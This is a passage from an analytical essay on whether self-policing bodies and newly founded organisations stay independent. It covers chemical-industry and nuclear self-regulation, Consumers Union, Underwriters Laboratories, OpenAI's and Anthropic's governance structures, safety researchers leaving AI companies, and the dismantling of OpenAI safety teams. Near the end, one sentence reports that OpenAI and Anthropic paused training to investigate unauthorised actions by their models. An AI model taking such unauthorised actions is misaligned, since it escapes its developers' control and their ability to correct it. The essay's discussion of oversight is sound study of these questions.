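Self-policing may work better on accidents, which destroy a company's own equipment, than on emissions, which mostly harm other people. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. This estimate assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution affected accidents only by affecting whether a company joined, which is questionable because such pressure might also make a company more careful in general. A second method, which compared members with similar non-members, gave a smaller but still real reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

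### Outside certification

The trade association's representative responded to the criticism in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005, all members needed outside certification. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) cites a federal report that credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme.

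Two later studies found no evidence that third-party certification reduced emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and detected no average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies compared members with non-members before and after certification was introduced and tried to correct for companies choosing to join. A certifier can confirm that a company has a management system, but the company can follow that system and still pollute as much as before.

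### Why INPO had more force

A shared reputation cannot explain the difference, because both industries had one. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies more after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry had formed Responsible Care. Together with King and Lenox's results, this suggests that Responsible Care may have protected the industry's reputation without making its members' plants cleaner. If so, it also reduced the members' incentive to improve.

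The nuclear utilities also had a financial stake in one another's safety, because they shared an insurer that would have to pay for an accident. There were few of them, and King and Lenox note that price regulation limited competition between them. Every nuclear operator belonged to INPO, whereas most chemical companies stayed out of Responsible Care.

Neither body had expelled a member for poor performance, but a utility suspended from INPO might have struggled to get insurance, whereas a chemical company could have carried on without Responsible Care. INPO also had its own inspectors and could take a serious case to the NRC, while the chemical association relied on its members to report on themselves. *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care funded by the Criminology Research Council, argues that most companies may comply voluntarily only if someone forces the free riders to comply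 as well.

Comparing the two cases cannot show which of these conditions mattered, because INPO had all of them and Responsible Care had almost none. Events within each case provide a little more evidence. The 2005 rule added outside checks to Responsible Care, but not a strong regulator or shared insurance, and nothing measurable changed. At Peach Bottom, inspection, peer pressure and the insurer were in place before 1987, but the company's leadership changed only after the NRC intervened. Both comparisons suggest that a credible regulator is especially important, although a single plant is weak evidence.

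The National Commission gives two examples of self-policing without such a regulator. In 2004 the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electricity companies avoided federal rules on coal ash by adopting a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The commission chose these cases as warnings, so they do not show how often self-policing fails.

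The commission thought an INPO for offshore drilling would be harder to run, because oil companies are more varied and guard their technology from competitors. But it pointed out that the government owns the seabed and could make membership a condition of drilling there. A law or licence can thus supply a sanction that an industry lacks. But if the NRC becomes less willing to close a plant, INPO will find it harder to persuade a reluctant utility to act.

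## Whether newly founded organisations stay independent

Founding a new body solves the problem only if the body stays independent, which premise F4 assumes. It starts without the old organisation's customers, investors and habits, but it needs an income immediately, and its funders may push it in the same direction as the old one. Founders can try to prevent this by choosing what income to accept, who controls the organisation, and what purpose to write into its charter. Consumers Union relied mainly on limiting the income it accepted. The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders wanted to build AI more safely than others would, needed too much money to turn investors away, so they relied on who controlled them and on their charters.

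### Consumers Union

Consumers Union, which publishes the magazine *Consumer Reports*, came out of a strike. In 1935 some employees of Consumers' Research, a product-testing organisation in New Jersey, tried to form a trade union, and its head, Frederick Schlink, fired them. According to the encyclopedia entry *Consumer Reports*, forty others then went on strike to demand a guaranteed minimum wage and their colleagues' reinstatement. Schlink accused the strikers of being communists and hired replacements. In February 1936 the strikers founded Consumers Union in New York.

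The dispute was about labour, not commerce. Consumers' Research already refused advertising, and the strikers kept that rule at Consumers Union. The case therefore shows that a rule about income can last, but not that founding a new body cures commercial capture. Ninety years later, Consumers Union still refuses advertising. It also takes no free samples, and LittleSis' *Consumers Union* reports that it employs several hundred mystery shoppers and technical experts to buy and test products.

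In the model of the overseer's choice, the fee *r* that a manufacturer could withdraw from Consumers Union is zero. The consumers who funded the organisation also controlled it. According to Duke University Libraries' *Consumer Reports Archives Exhibitions*, its first president, Colston Warne, described the laboratory in 1936 as owned and controlled by organised consumers. Because its shoppers buy products off the shelf, no manufacturer can deny Consumers Union access, which makes premise F2 unusually easy to satisfy.

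But readers have preferences too. The magazine, founded by strikers, at first reported on working conditions in the factories as well as on the products, but later stopped covering working conditions. *Consumer Reports* now also earns commissions when readers buy through some of the shopping links on its website. The commissions do not depend on which brand a reader picks, so the conflict is mild, but they give the magazine a small stake in readers buying something.

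Independence has not guaranteed accuracy either. In January 2007 the magazine reported that most of the infant car seats it had crash-tested had failed. It withdrew the report within weeks because the laboratory had run the side-impact tests at far too high a speed.

### Underwriters Laboratories

Underwriters Laboratories tests whether products are safe. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, started it in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers. Unlike the neutral payer in the Gujarat experiment, these insurers had good reason to want accurate results, because they had to pay if a faulty lamp passed the test and burned down an insured house.

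Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' money. A company that wants the UL mark on its product pays for the tests, much as a bond issuer pays for a rating. It can also shop around, because the American workplace safety agency has run a programme since 1988 that recognises competing laboratories.

In 2012 the non-profit moved its testing into a for-profit company, and in April 2024 that company, UL Solutions, listed on the New York Stock Exchange at $28 a share. Its non-profit parent, which writes safety standards, sold the shares and kept the proceeds. The parent also kept shares with ten votes each, which gave it nearly all the voting power.

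Outside shareholders therefore cannot replace the board. But managers now have to explain their profits to the market every quarter, and the parent gains when the share price rises. None of this shows that the tests have become more lenient. Published standards leave a tester less room for judgement than a rating agency has, and a mark that nobody trusted would be worthless. But reputation alone is a weak safeguard, since S&P also had a reputation to protect when it began charging issuers and its ratings rose.

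### OpenAI's non-profit control

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit and promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Backers pledged $1 billion, but donations came to about $130 million. By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing, so they created a company that could take investment while the non-profit kept control.

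OpenAI's "capped-profit" company limited what investors could earn. The first investors could get back at most 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

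The board used its main power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes the pressure campaign that followed, by Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists and staff with valuable equity. Microsoft offered to hire anyone who left. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95% of staff signed a letter demanding the board's resignation. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal lost their seats.

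OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman and owed shareholders no duty to raise profits, so the structure protected them from investors. It did not protect the organisation, because the directors could not make the staff stay or Microsoft keep supplying money and computers. Without these, the non-profit would have controlled very little.

It is less clear how much this shows about safety. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than a concern about AI safety. The board also gave the staff little explanation. The directors might have kept more support if they had published a specific finding about a dangerous model, though the equity would still have been at stake.

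Investors then made part of their funding conditional on OpenAI restructuring. A 2025 funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank could have shrunk from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. OpenAI had proposed in December 2024 to end the non-profit's control, but it dropped this part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities.

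OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 removed the caps on profit and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director, and Stokel-Walker gives its stake as 26%. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

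This is a real veto, and a public official helped to secure it, but it would be hard to use. The chief executive or a delegate first decides whether a model is safe enough, and the committee must review the work of a company that has dissolved several of its safety teams. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for them not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors are further removed from the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

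The charter has weakened as well. OpenAI repeated the promise about financial return in its tax filings for years, but left it out of the filing for 2024, along with the word "safely". OpenAI could list its shares as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. One person whom Fortune (2026) interviewed expects that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to amend the 2025 agreement if the structure depresses the share price.

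### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2021, two years before OpenAI's board crisis, Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Amodei had written most of OpenAI's charter. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reports that the founders wanted to build a safety-first company from the ground up. They set it up as a public benefit corporation. Its original charter, quoted in Willison (2026), committed it to developing AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. Both phrases are too broad to determine whether the company should release a particular model. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a company for neglecting its public benefit.

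Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the overseer that the company's founders added, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the directors, and the number of those directors grew in stages towards a majority. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, although the founders were involved in selecting the first ones.

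The trust also had a failsafe that allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change it without the trustees' consent, as its legal designers explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). This is sensible for an untested arrangement, since trustees can make mistakes. But AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, and had not published the details.

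The trust has been slow to use its powers. Its appointees became a majority of the board only in April 2026, as the business ethics professor Kingston notes, and one of them resigned the following month. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the seat was still vacant in early October, leaving three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders, with Amodei, as chief executive, able to break a tie.

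Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and its filings describe a new division of power. The trust still chooses a nominal majority of the seven directors. The Founder LLC, which the seven founders own, holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

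The trust's majority on the board depends on one seat. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the trust alone elects three directors and that shareholders, with the founders in the majority, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, to appoint or remove that director. If the founders withhold consent, the trust has three sure votes out of seven.

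The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to work through directors and need the seventh director's vote. It is also unclear whether a dispute over a dangerous model would reach the board. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that nothing in the prospectus seemed to require managers to defer to the board.

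Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule even a united trust. The trust gains real control only once enough founders have left, and Mowshowitz thinks it still looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Four days before the prospectus became public, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important decisions but that its governing terms had not been disclosed.

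In 2023 Anthropic's general counsel assured worried investors that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen there. The new structure makes that more likely to be true, because it makes the founders hard to remove. Public shareholders cannot remove them for slowing down for safety's sake, but the trustees would also struggle to remove them for failing to slow down. For now, Anthropic's purpose therefore rests mainly on the seven founders, who together own about 10% of the company. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) values their stake at nearly $150 billion. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces their personal interest in the share price, although a founder may still want the price to rise so that the charities receive more.

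Control over votes also doesn't prevent pressure from lenders and suppliers. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments and has to earn the money to pay for them. Its partners' shares carry no general vote, but *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic delayed a profitable model and missed a target, it could lose funding without any shareholder casting a vote.

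### The case for competing at the frontier

Anthropic responds to such worries by arguing that other companies will build powerful AI whether or not it does. If so, staying out would not prevent the danger and would leave the decisions to developers who care less about safety. Anthropic also argues that safety researchers need the most capable models, because some failures may not appear in weaker ones, and that a company with a leading product can show competitors and governments that safer practices are affordable.

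In Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei argues that the goal of building safe AI leads to commercial success because business customers want models that are easy to control and understand.

Some evidence supports this case. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and within nine months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar ones. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department declared it a supply-chain risk. The refusal was expensive, which makes it the kind of evidence premise R3 requires. But the company's leaders chose to refuse, so their decision is little evidence about whether the trust could have forced them to.

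Critics reply that a rival company has to raise money from the same investors and keep up with the same competitors as the company its founders left. Suppose a company that spends all its money on larger models doubles in size every year. A rival that starts at the same size spends a tenth of its money on safety work that earns nothing, and so grows by a factor of only 1.8 each year. After five years the rival is about 59% as large. To keep pace, it would need its reputation for safety to make the rest of its spending about 11% more productive. Amodei is in effect betting that it will. If it doesn't, the rival has to cut the safety work or lose the influence that justified founding it.

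The prospectus gives the critics some support. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will not slow the development of frontier models on its own, because a slowdown has to cover the whole industry, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. This position is coherent, since a company that paused alone might only lose customers to its rivals. But it makes a slowdown, the most important safety measure, depend on competitors, whatever the charter or the trustees require. In the filing, Anthropic does warn investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its purpose. According to HeadTopics, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said that the real test will come when the public benefit is costly.

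A new organisation can also intensify competition. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic's wanted a safer company than OpenAI, but each founding gave the existing companies another competitor. Whether the gain in safety practice justified the faster development is a matter of judgement, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without them.

### Different pressures on watchdogs and rivals

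A watchdog can refuse money from the companies it monitors and still do its job. Consumers Union can fund its work through subscriptions because it only has to buy a sample of each washing machine it tests. In AI, the evaluator METR is similarly funded by donations and does not charge the companies whose models it tests. A watchdog with a smaller budget runs fewer tests, but it can report the results just as honestly. The people it reports on also have no shares in it and no seats on its board. They can put pressure on it mainly by restricting access, as when an AI developer withholds an unreleased model, which a watchdog cannot simply buy as it would a washing machine. They can also ignore what it publishes.

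A rival does not depend on anyone for access, and it can act on its conclusions without persuading anyone else. But it cannot stay small, because it needs about as much capital as its competitors. It also usually pays staff partly in shares, which gives them a reason to resist a costly safety decision, as OpenAI's directors discovered. According to The Paypers, Anthropic's listing will create thousands of millionaires on paper among its current and former employees. On Mowshowitz's reading, they are among the people who could help the founders overrule the trust.

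Like a watchdog, Underwriters Laboratories judges other companies' products. But it competes with other laboratories for those companies' fees, so it also has some of a rival's reasons to please customers. An AI evaluator that sold its tests to developers would be in much the same position, but without the fire insurers who first gave the laboratory a reason to be strict.

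## What happens when reformers leave

When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, they could no longer argue for safety from inside it. The people who leave to found a new body are often those who most wanted to reform the old one. Anyone arguing for a new body therefore has to consider what the old organisation loses as well as what the new one achieves.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is about how people respond when an organisation they depend on gets worse. They can leave ("exit") or complain and try to change it ("voice"). Managers learn that something is wrong when people leave, and can also learn what it is when people complain. They have more reason to listen to a complaint from someone who could easily leave.

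But exit can also cause an organisation to lose its critics. In one of Hirschman's examples, a publicly funded school gets worse, and the parents who care most about quality are the first to move their children to private schools. These parents are also the best able to explain what has gone wrong. The school keeps its public funding and receives fewer complaints.

Loyalty delays exit and gives complaints more time to work. This effect is less reliable in workplaces than Hirschman suggested, because managers may treat criticism as disloyalty, and when they do, loyal employees keep quiet.

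Political scientists have turned the theory into a small game. Suppose a company takes computing time worth 1 from its safety team and gives it to a product team. The safety staff can accept this and get 0, leave and get *E*, or complain, which lowers their final payoff by *c*. If they complain and the company gives the time back, they get 1 − *c*. If it refuses, they can still leave and get *E* − *c*, or stay and get −*c*. Keeping them is worth *L* to the company.

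The company gives in only if *E* > 0, so that the staff would leave if refused, and *L* > 1, so that losing them would hurt the company more than giving up the computing time. Even then, the staff complain only if 1 − *c* > *E*. If *c* is 0.2 and *E* is 0.3, complaining gets them 0.8, which is more than the 0.3 they get by leaving. If *E* is 0.9, they do better to leave without complaining. Safety researchers with excellent offers elsewhere may be in this position, where their threat to leave is credible but they have little reason to complain first.

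If both sides knew all these numbers, a company that was going to give in would never have taken the computing time. Real disputes probably happen because somebody has misjudged *E* or *L*.

### The argument for staying

The argument for staying has three premises:

- V1. Whoever replaced the reformers would care less about the organisation's purpose.
- V2. The reformers have real influence inside.
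- V3. They can tell when that influence has ended.

V1 is doubtful for popular jobs. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay by a researcher about to join a frontier AI company's safety team, points out that far more people want these jobs than the companies can hire. The next candidate may be just as committed. V1 is stronger if the company would leave the job empty, or if a whole team is thinking of leaving together.

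*Ten people on the inside* defends V2 in an unfavourable case. It imagines an AI company that is careless about the risk that its models will act against their developers' intentions, but has ten employees who take that risk seriously. They have little political capital, so they can only introduce safety measures that bother the company less than firing them would. The essay argues that ten such people could still reduce the risk substantially.

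Critics of the essay replied that nearly every useful measure makes somebody's work harder, so the ten would soon run out of goodwill. The two sides also disagreed about how much computing power the ten would get. If the company had 1,000 researchers, an equal share would be 1%. The optimists thought the group might get 3%, while one critic guessed 0.3% but agreed that this would be enough for some useful work.

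V3 may be the hardest premise to defend, because working at a company can change the judgement staff need to decide when to leave. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* warns that people's views tend to move towards those of their colleagues, perhaps too slowly for them to notice, though it allows that the colleagues may be right. Staff could write down in advance what would make them resign and show the list to a friend outside the company. But a manager could keep postponing a promised safety review without ever triggering a condition on the list.

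### The argument for leaving

The argument for leaving also has three premises:

- X1. Safety work inside gives the organisation a better reputation for safety than it deserves.
- X2. Pay and shares bias the judgement of people who stay.
- X3. People outside can say what employees cannot.

Critics of AI companies call the problem in X1 "safetywashing". A company can use its safety research to reassure customers and regulators even if the research hardly affects its products. But X1 implies that the public would be safer if AI companies spent less on safety, which is hard to believe unless the work is nearly useless. Good safety work can also hurt a company's reputation, for example when its staff report that a model has dangerous abilities. And a resignation does not remove a company's undeserved reputation for safety if the company then announces a bigger safety team.

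X2 is plausible, but leaving doesn't fully solve the problem. Former employees may still own shares that they cannot yet sell. Until May 2024, OpenAI used departing employees' shares to get them to sign agreements not to criticise it.

Owning shares does not always stop employees from seeing the risks, either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that concern rises with seniority at AI companies. Both still worked at Anthropic. Shares may reduce employees' willingness to act on their concerns more than they reduce the concerns themselves.

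People who leave an organisation gain the freedom to speak but gradually know less about it. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees said in an open letter that AI companies held "substantial non-public information" about the abilities and risks of their systems. According to NBC Los Angeles, they added that the companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. A former employee can describe what the company knew when they left, but probably not what it has learned since.

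### Timnit Gebru and the DAIR Institute

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru joined Google in 2018 hoping to change it from within, according to Communications of the ACM's *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*. She and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. In late 2020 a manager asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it.

According to Gebru's account in The New Republic's *Who Gets a Say in Our Dystopian Tech Future?*, she offered to remove her name from the paper if Google explained how it had reviewed it and set out a process for future papers. She said she would otherwise leave at a later date. Google treated this as a resignation and accepted it at once.

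In the game's terms, Gebru backed a complaint with a threat to leave, and Google decided that keeping her was worth less than what she was asking for. More than 1,600 Google employees signed a protest, but they were only about 1% of the workforce, and signing did not commit them to resign. Threatening to leave was more effective at OpenAI in 2023, where it helped bring back Sam Altman, but the staff there used the threat against the board that oversaw the company.

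Gebru's former team soon lost its other leader, Mitchell. In January 2021 Google locked her out of its network, as Grant and Bass (2021) reported. In February it combined its AI ethics work under a vice president, Marian Croak. Days later it dismissed Mitchell and said she had removed confidential documents, according to Fortune (2021). In May Croak promised to double the number of AI ethics researchers to 200.

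A year after promising to double its AI ethics team, Google would not say how many people it had hired. Former team members told Tech Brew that they had seen little progress (*One year after promising to double AI ethics team*, 2022). Two of them, Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker, had left to join Gebru, much as the parents in Hirschman's example followed one another out of the school. A member of the reorganised division said that other parts of Google, such as Search and YouTube, did not have to ask the division for reviews.

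Things got worse at Google after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees, who said Google had told staff responsible for safety and ethics not to get in the way of new AI products. In March 2023, members of the product review team found that the chatbot Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter said the team's head, Jen Gennai, overruled them. Gennai replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority.

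It is hard to know how much of this Gebru could have prevented by staying. Google had tried to block her paper while she worked there, and competition from ChatGPT would have put any ethics team under pressure.

Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, exactly a year after she announced her removal from Google. SiliconANGLE's *AI researcher Timnit Gebru launches Distributed AI Research Institute* (2021) quotes her as wanting an institution with "a different set of incentive structures". DAIR started with $3.7 million, according to Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021). DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) lists its funders as four foundations, including Ford and MacArthur.

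DAIR's researchers could choose their own subjects and publish without a company's approval. One built a set of images for studying the legacy of apartheid in South African cities. Others have worked with the people who label data and filter out violent material for AI companies. Google would have had little reason to pay for a therapy programme for these workers, but *Mental Health Support for Data Laborers* describes how DAIR supported Kauna Malgwi, a psychologist and former Facebook moderator, in designing one.

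In exchange, Gebru gave up access to Google's products before release and any say in whether to release them. DAIR's researchers could criticise Bard only once it was public, and they could not have written the internal risk evaluation. In the Communications of the ACM interview, Gebru said DAIR had no concrete plans to audit algorithms. It has criticised the whole industry rather than overseen any one company.

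Gebru has also worried about DAIR's own independence. In a DAIR statement on its second anniversary, she wrote that it would probably one day take a position that upset someone powerful in the non-profit world, putting everyone's job at risk. DAIR has considered earning money from consulting, which would make it less dependent on foundations but might make it more dependent on clients. Gebru has at least kept a public voice. Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports that in 2026 she won the Right Livelihood Award for criticising the concentration of power in the AI industry.

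### Facebook's integrity staff

Facebook's integrity staff work against misinformation, fake accounts and other abuse of the platform. In October 2019 Jeff Allen, one of its data scientists, wrote an internal report on troll farms, organised groups that post misleading or provocative material. Allen found that their pages were reaching about 140 million Americans a month. He left soon after, and the public did not see the report until MIT Technology Review published it in September 2021.

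The following month Allen launched the Integrity Institute with Sahar Massachi, an engineer who had also left Facebook. Its members have done integrity work at many companies. Some still do, so a person can join without giving up influence inside their company.

The Integrity Institute could compare platforms in public, which a platform's own staff could not easily do. In 2022 it began to measure how much each platform amplified misinformation by comparing the engagement on a false post with the same account's average engagement per post. If an account usually gets 200 likes and shares per post, and a false post gets 1,000, the amplification factor is 5.

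Inside Facebook, Allen could have found out how many people saw each post, and colleagues could test a change to the ranking system on real users. The Integrity Institute had to rely mostly on public counts of likes and shares. In August 2024 Facebook's parent company, Meta, closed CrowdTangle, which outside researchers had used to follow posts.

Facebook broke up its civic integrity team, which worked on elections, in December 2020. It moved the members into a larger organisation and said this would let it apply their methods more widely. Allen and Massachi had already left, but most of the team was still there when Facebook broke it up.

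Frances Haugen, a product manager on Facebook's civic integrity team, lost confidence in the company after it broke up the team. She stayed until the following spring, copied thousands of pages of internal research, and later gave them to the authorities and the press. The documents led to hearings in Congress and had far more effect than a resignation letter could have. This complicates the choice between staying and leaving, since her public criticism carried weight because she had stayed long enough to collect the evidence. But leaking documents carries legal risks and works only once, because a company can restrict its staff's access afterwards.

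### Miles Brundage and AVERI

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 on better terms than Gebru had left Google. His teams had started OpenAI's outside testing programme and led work on its first reports on new models' risks. In his last job there, he advised its leaders on their readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

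Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that OpenAI's limits on publishing had become too much for him, although he had helped to write them and thought some limits reasonable. Others at OpenAI had faced similar problems. According to Fortune (2024), Altman had criticised Helen Toner, then a director, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company.

Brundage also wanted to be less biased, and found it hard to be impartial about people he worked with every day. He had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. This adds to V3, because an adviser's influence can run out even while managers are still listening.

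OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. Its economists moved under the company's new chief economist, and the others joined various teams. Brundage worked with a colleague, Josh Achiam, to hand over some of the team's projects. But one member, Rosie Campbell, resigned within weeks and wrote that she could not see a place to continue that kind of work at OpenAI. It is unclear whether Brundage's resignation caused the break-up or OpenAI would have reorganised the team anyway.

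In January 2026 Brundage launched AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of frontier AI companies. He could now publish without his former employer's approval and argue for rules that would bind it. He also expected policymakers to take his warnings about the speed of AI progress more seriously, since they often dismissed such warnings from the industry as hype.

Brundage accepted that he would lose access to some information about the newest systems. In 2024 he thought the loss was tolerable, partly because the models inside the companies were not much more capable than those on sale. The gap may matter more now. Nolan reports that in August 2026 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than the best one it had released.

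OpenAI offered money, computing credits and early access to models to the non-profit Brundage planned to start, and promised not to review its publications in advance. When he left OpenAI, Brundage had not decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise the non-profit's independence or make it look compromised. The promise would protect the non-profit's right to publish, but OpenAI could still end the support after an unwelcome report.

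### When a resignation prompts others to speak

Google, Facebook and OpenAI all reorganised or broke up the teams that these reformers had worked on. This fits Hirschman's warning about losing the people who care most, but it is weak evidence that their departures did the damage, because the same commercial pressure could have driven the reformers out and weakened their teams. None of the new bodies took over its founders' old work, which only the old organisation could continue. DAIR does not review Google's products, the Integrity Institute cannot change Facebook's ranking system, and AVERI does not advise OpenAI's board.

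Hirschman later found a case in which exit strengthened voice. In 1989 so many people were leaving East Germany that others who wanted to stay held street protests to demand change. Something similar happened on a much smaller scale at Anthropic in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger and Marks spoke out in response and confirmed some of what he said.

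Coxon had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing to build powerful AI first because they believed no rival would be as responsible. This argument applies V1 to a whole company and has the same weakness, because a rival's staff may believe the same about their own company. Each company then has a reason to continue that depends on distrusting the others.

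Hubinger and Marks did not have to resign to speak, which counts against X3. But a month later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, for reasons the two sides dispute, and this may have made employees elsewhere more cautious.

That July, more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies had also acted together, signing a letter that called for tools to slow the automation of AI research. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some training, partly in response to such concerns, while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models. Both companies were still working on more powerful models. They would struggle to replace 1,300 employees, though they could probably replace one researcher who resigned in protest.

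## Safety teams inside AI companies

From day to day, an AI company's safety depends on relatively small teams that test new models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards and advise managers on whether a model is ready to release. At NASA, Arthur Andersen and Boeing, internal overseers were weak when they lacked a veto, their own budget, a reporting line that bypassed the managers they oversaw, or protection against removal. AI safety teams can be judged by the same four criteria.

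OpenAI is the best-documented case, largely because many of its safety staff have left and described what they saw. This makes the record somewhat one-sided, since satisfied employees have less reason to write about their employer.

### OpenAI's changing teams

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Transformer describes the promise as 20% of the company's total, which would have been more generous. If OpenAI's computing power had tripled over the four years, the promised amount would have been less than 7% of the total.

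Fortune reported that the team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power, as NBC Los Angeles reported. Sutskever left the same month. OpenAI then merged the rest of the team into its wider research under another co-founder, John Schulman, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Creates Oversight Board Featuring Sam Altman After Dissolving Safety Team* (2024). Schulman left for Anthropic that August. The promise did not amount to a separate budget because the managers who made it also controlled the computers, much as NASA's programmes controlled the money for their own safety staff.

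OpenAI disbanded Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team in October 2024. In February 2026 it closed the Mission Alignment team, whose job was to keep OpenAI's models in line with the company's values, according to ETV Bharat (2026). It was the third such team OpenAI had disbanded in 21 months.

The Preparedness team, which dates from late 2023, lasted longer. It assessed whether new models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone to make a biological weapon. None of its three heads held the job for a year:

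- Aleksander Mądry led it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning. Less than a week later, a group of senators wrote to Sam Altman with questions about safety. OpenAI said Mądry would still work on safety in the new job.
- Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and stepped down in spring 2025. He announced that he had become an "intern" in a team working on healthcare.
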